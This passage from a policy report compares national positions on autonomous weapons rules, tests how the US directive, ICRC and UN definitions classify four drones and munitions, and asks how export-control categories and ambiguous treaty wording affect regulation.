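- **The United States** prefers voluntary norms. In a 2025 paper the United States argued that the law of war already provides the framework for weapons that use AI. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and for states to exchange information voluntarily about their own practice.
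- **Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, and expects autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian benefits. It accepts that people must keep control but wants each state to decide how.
- **China** supports the development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. Its September statement did not say whether the rules should be binding.
- **India** wants the discussions to continue and opposes a parallel process elsewhere. It also warned against stigmatising emerging technologies or obstructing legitimate research.
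- **The states seeking a treaty** include Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the push for a protocol in November. Austria had argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if they were not going to be negotiations.

Some governments take a middle position. Switzerland wants binding law but would accept an instrument that mixes binding and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate, but also to accept a weaker mandate if that was what everyone could agree on.

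### Four machines under three definitions

The table applies the published definitions to four machines from earlier sections. A government could reach different answers.

| | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC definition | UN characterisation (2026) | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harpy searching an area for radars** | Autonomous | Covered | Covered | Orders to attack one known radar site |
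| **MQ-9 whose crew chooses each target** | Not autonomous | Not covered | Not covered | A program that selects targets |
| **Shahed-136 on fixed coordinates** | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Not covered | A camera and a program that searches for targets |
| **Small drone guiding itself to a marked target** | Semi-autonomous | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Permission to find another target if it loses the first |

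The Harpy is the only one of the four that clearly meets all three definitions. Its crew chooses a type of radar, and the munition finds a particular radar of that type. Sari uses it as the standard example of a weapon that actually selects targets.

Even so, the crew's orders could change the answer. If the crew knows that an air defence battery has three radars and sends Harpys only to that site, it has arguably determined a specific group of targets. That would make the same munition semi-autonomous under the directive and would have excluded it under the June draft. None of the texts gives a maximum size for a group, so another commander might describe every radar in a province as one group.

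Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could keep using Harpys against radars if it followed the proposal's limits. The supervision requirement would be hard to meet with a Harpy that nobody can contact after launch.

The word "capable" is hard to apply to the MQ-9. An ordinary MQ-9 has a crew that selects the target and orders the shot. If the manufacturer installs a locked program that can do both, the aircraft may already be capable of autonomous attack in the UN sense, even though its crew has never used the program. The drone is an autonomous weapon from the day of delivery if capability includes locked functions; otherwise, it becomes one when the buyer enters a code to unlock the program.

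None of the definitions treats a Shahed-136 flying to fixed coordinates as autonomous, because a person chose the target. It may still fly for hours without anyone intervening. At about 180 km/h, a 1,000 km flight takes some five and a half hours, and civilians may have arrived at the target since it was chosen. A weapon outside the definitions can be as dangerous to civilians as one they cover. The ordinary law of war still applies to the attack.

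The **small drone** is the most borderline case. Its pilot marks a vehicle, the radio link fails and the software completes the attack. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. The ICRC counts tracking as part of selecting a target, so in its view the software does a little of the selecting, even though the pilot chose the vehicle.

Suppose the vehicle disappears behind a building. If the program then ends the attack, only the pilot has chosen a target, but if it is allowed to lock on to any similar vehicle nearby, it can select one that no person has seen. With ten minutes of battery left, the drone could search 15 km of road. Sari makes the same point about homing missiles, which come closer to autonomous weapons as the operator widens the area and the class of target. On a cheap drone, the operator could set both from a menu.

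The MTCR sorts these machines differently. It puts the MQ-9 in Category I, the Harpy and the Shahed in Category II, and the small drone outside its entries for complete systems. These categories do not indicate whether a weapon selects its own targets.

### Moving a definition to a new job

Export control categories have repeatedly worked less well outside the setting they were written for. When the Security Council copied the MTCR list into Resolution 2231, it included entries on drones that had little to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran used the mismatch in its defence. The Arms Trade Treaty's minimum scope comes from a reporting register and has the same gaps.

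The UN characterisation would also work poorly in an export list. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari explains in the EJIL: Talk! post that this excluded equipment that only helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair said that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. The components that make up the autonomous weapon can change from one attack to the next, so it isn't always possible to identify them in advance.

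A military lawyer can handle this by examining the combination an army plans to use, but a company that exports only the computer can't, because it has to classify the computer before shipment. If a government copied the UN wording into its control list, the company might need a licence for a general-purpose product because some buyer could connect it to a weapon. Export lists use the phrase "specially designed" to avoid this, and the deleted words about functional integration served a similar purpose.

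The characterisation can also be too narrow for other purposes. SIPRI points out that the group's rolling text would not cover AI systems that recommend targets to people, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. A government worried about exports of such software would need to add a separate entry to its export control list.

### Whether one state's reinterpretation weakens a shared rule

Critics of the American decisions on large drones predicted that other governments would follow, but they have not yet named one that cited those decisions to justify a sale. There is therefore little evidence that one state's reinterpretation spreads to others.

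A state can change its practice a great deal while the agreed text stays the same. The United States was able to do this with large drones between 2020 and 2025 because the MTCR guidelines leave each government to judge its own exports.

Russia's position would give states similar discretion under rules on autonomous weapons. If every state decides what human control requires, a government could count a general approval before launch as enough, with no check on the particular target, and still comply with the text. Other states could object to the policy but could not easily call it a breach. Austria warned in September about a multitude of national interpretations, and the missile regime's history supports this warning.

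### Naming a technology or naming a function

Drafters often hear that they should describe what a weapon does, because the technology will change. The export record supports this only in part.

Export control entries that named a technology went out of date quickly. The US control on software for training image-recognition networks lasted three years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the one on model weights. But entries based on functions also had trouble. Wassenaar members dropped their test for autonomous flight once cheap drones could fly autonomously, and the State Department rewrote its entry on swarming less than two years after defending it.

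Mines are the counterexample. The convention's 1996 protocol defines them by what sets them off. Fuzes and sensors have changed in the 30 years since, but the definition still works because mines never had a civilian market. Definitions based on a function seem to become outdated when civilian products gain that function. Civilians have uses for products that fly a route or keep formation, but not for ones that attack a target.

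This favours the UN group's approach, which characterises autonomous weapons without naming any technology. A Harpy from the 1980s fits that characterisation even though it uses no machine learning. Bode and Watts recommend banning machine learning in targeting, but that ban alone would not cover the Harpy, so they combine it with other limits. A rule about functions also addresses part of India's concern about stigmatising technologies, because it does not apply to image recognition until someone connects it to a weapon.

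For export officials the advantage is smaller. They often see only the recognition program or the camera, and those do have civil buyers.

### What ambiguity does for agreement

Vague wording helped the expert group adopt a report. The United States praised the characterisation as flexible. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. The group also agreed that people must exercise control and judgement. Italy noted that they could do so directly or indirectly, while Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to do it in practice.

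The November decision took this further by using the word "instrument". States that want a treaty and states that oppose one could both accept the term, because it leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

In export control, leaving a definition unsettled seems to cause problems later, when governments apply it to a particular machine. The MTCR's members agreed on a 300 km range threshold in 1987 without settling how to measure range, which led to the Black Shaheen dispute. They then fixed the definition, which they could do because they still met regularly and wanted the regime to work. The parties to the INF Treaty also had a commission for such disputes, but they argued about armed drones until the treaty ended.

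Ambiguity is therefore tolerable if the parties have a forum for resolving it and a reason to do so. The expert group will be that forum until 2028, but it is less certain that all parties have a reason, since a state that opposes binding rules loses nothing if the meaning of "identify" stays open. The group also decides by consensus, the same rule that stopped the MTCR from adopting the American speed test.

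### How much the two fields have borrowed

There is little evidence that negotiators or national officials have taken their terms from export controls. The group's December 2025 draft has no technical thresholds. It recommends limits on the duration and area of an attack and on the number of engagements, but leaves the figures to commanders.

Under one clause in that draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law of war. They could keep or transfer a minimum quantity for training and countermeasures, but would have to destroy those weapons afterwards. This exception closely resembles the one in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the drafters were probably working from disarmament treaties. The clause doesn't mention licences, end users or control lists.

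National policy gives no further guidance. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 left foreign sales of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's existing technology security procedures and set no separate test for them. The State Department's 2025 entry on large underwater vessels uses the phrase "without human interaction", which sounds like the directive, but the phrase applies to how long a vessel can operate, not to targeting.

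In the best example of borrowing, though, export officials seem to have taken a definition from the law of war. The US Munitions List defines a mine in almost the same words as the convention's 1996 protocol.

### Rules on use and rules on transfer

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that the failure of export lists to capture autonomy is weak evidence about whether states could regulate autonomous attacks directly. The lists have failed largely because they bind exporters, who have to rely on what is visible months or years before an attack and don't know the orders, the place or the weapon's settings. A commander knows all three, so a rule on use can allow a Harpy over an empty desert and forbid the same Harpy near a town. The law of war already restricts many things that no customs officer could detect, including attacks on civilians.

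The objection is right about thresholds. A rule on use doesn't need a numerical threshold like 500 kg or three hours, and the growth of the civil drone market is no reason to doubt that armies can keep a person in charge of an attack.

The UN texts have always covered more than use. The December draft also covered design, development, manufacture and transfer. A government that accepted its transfer clause would have to tell its licensing officials which weapons the clause forbids, and those officials would face the same difficulties with software and settings as before. Rules on use also depend on other states believing that an army follows them. An outsider trying to find out whether a person approved a strike can see no more of the software than an export inspector can, and usually sees less.

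The strength of this reply depends on how many weapons a transfer clause would cover. The December wording applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and very few fit that description. A Harpy does not, since an army can lawfully use it against a military radar far from civilians. A small drone that hunts for tanks does not either, if it can recognise them reliably and its crew sends it where there is nothing else to hit. Even if the final instrument included a clause like this, nearly every sale of an autonomous weapon would still go through the ordinary licensing system, where officials would classify the weapon by its range, payload and parts.
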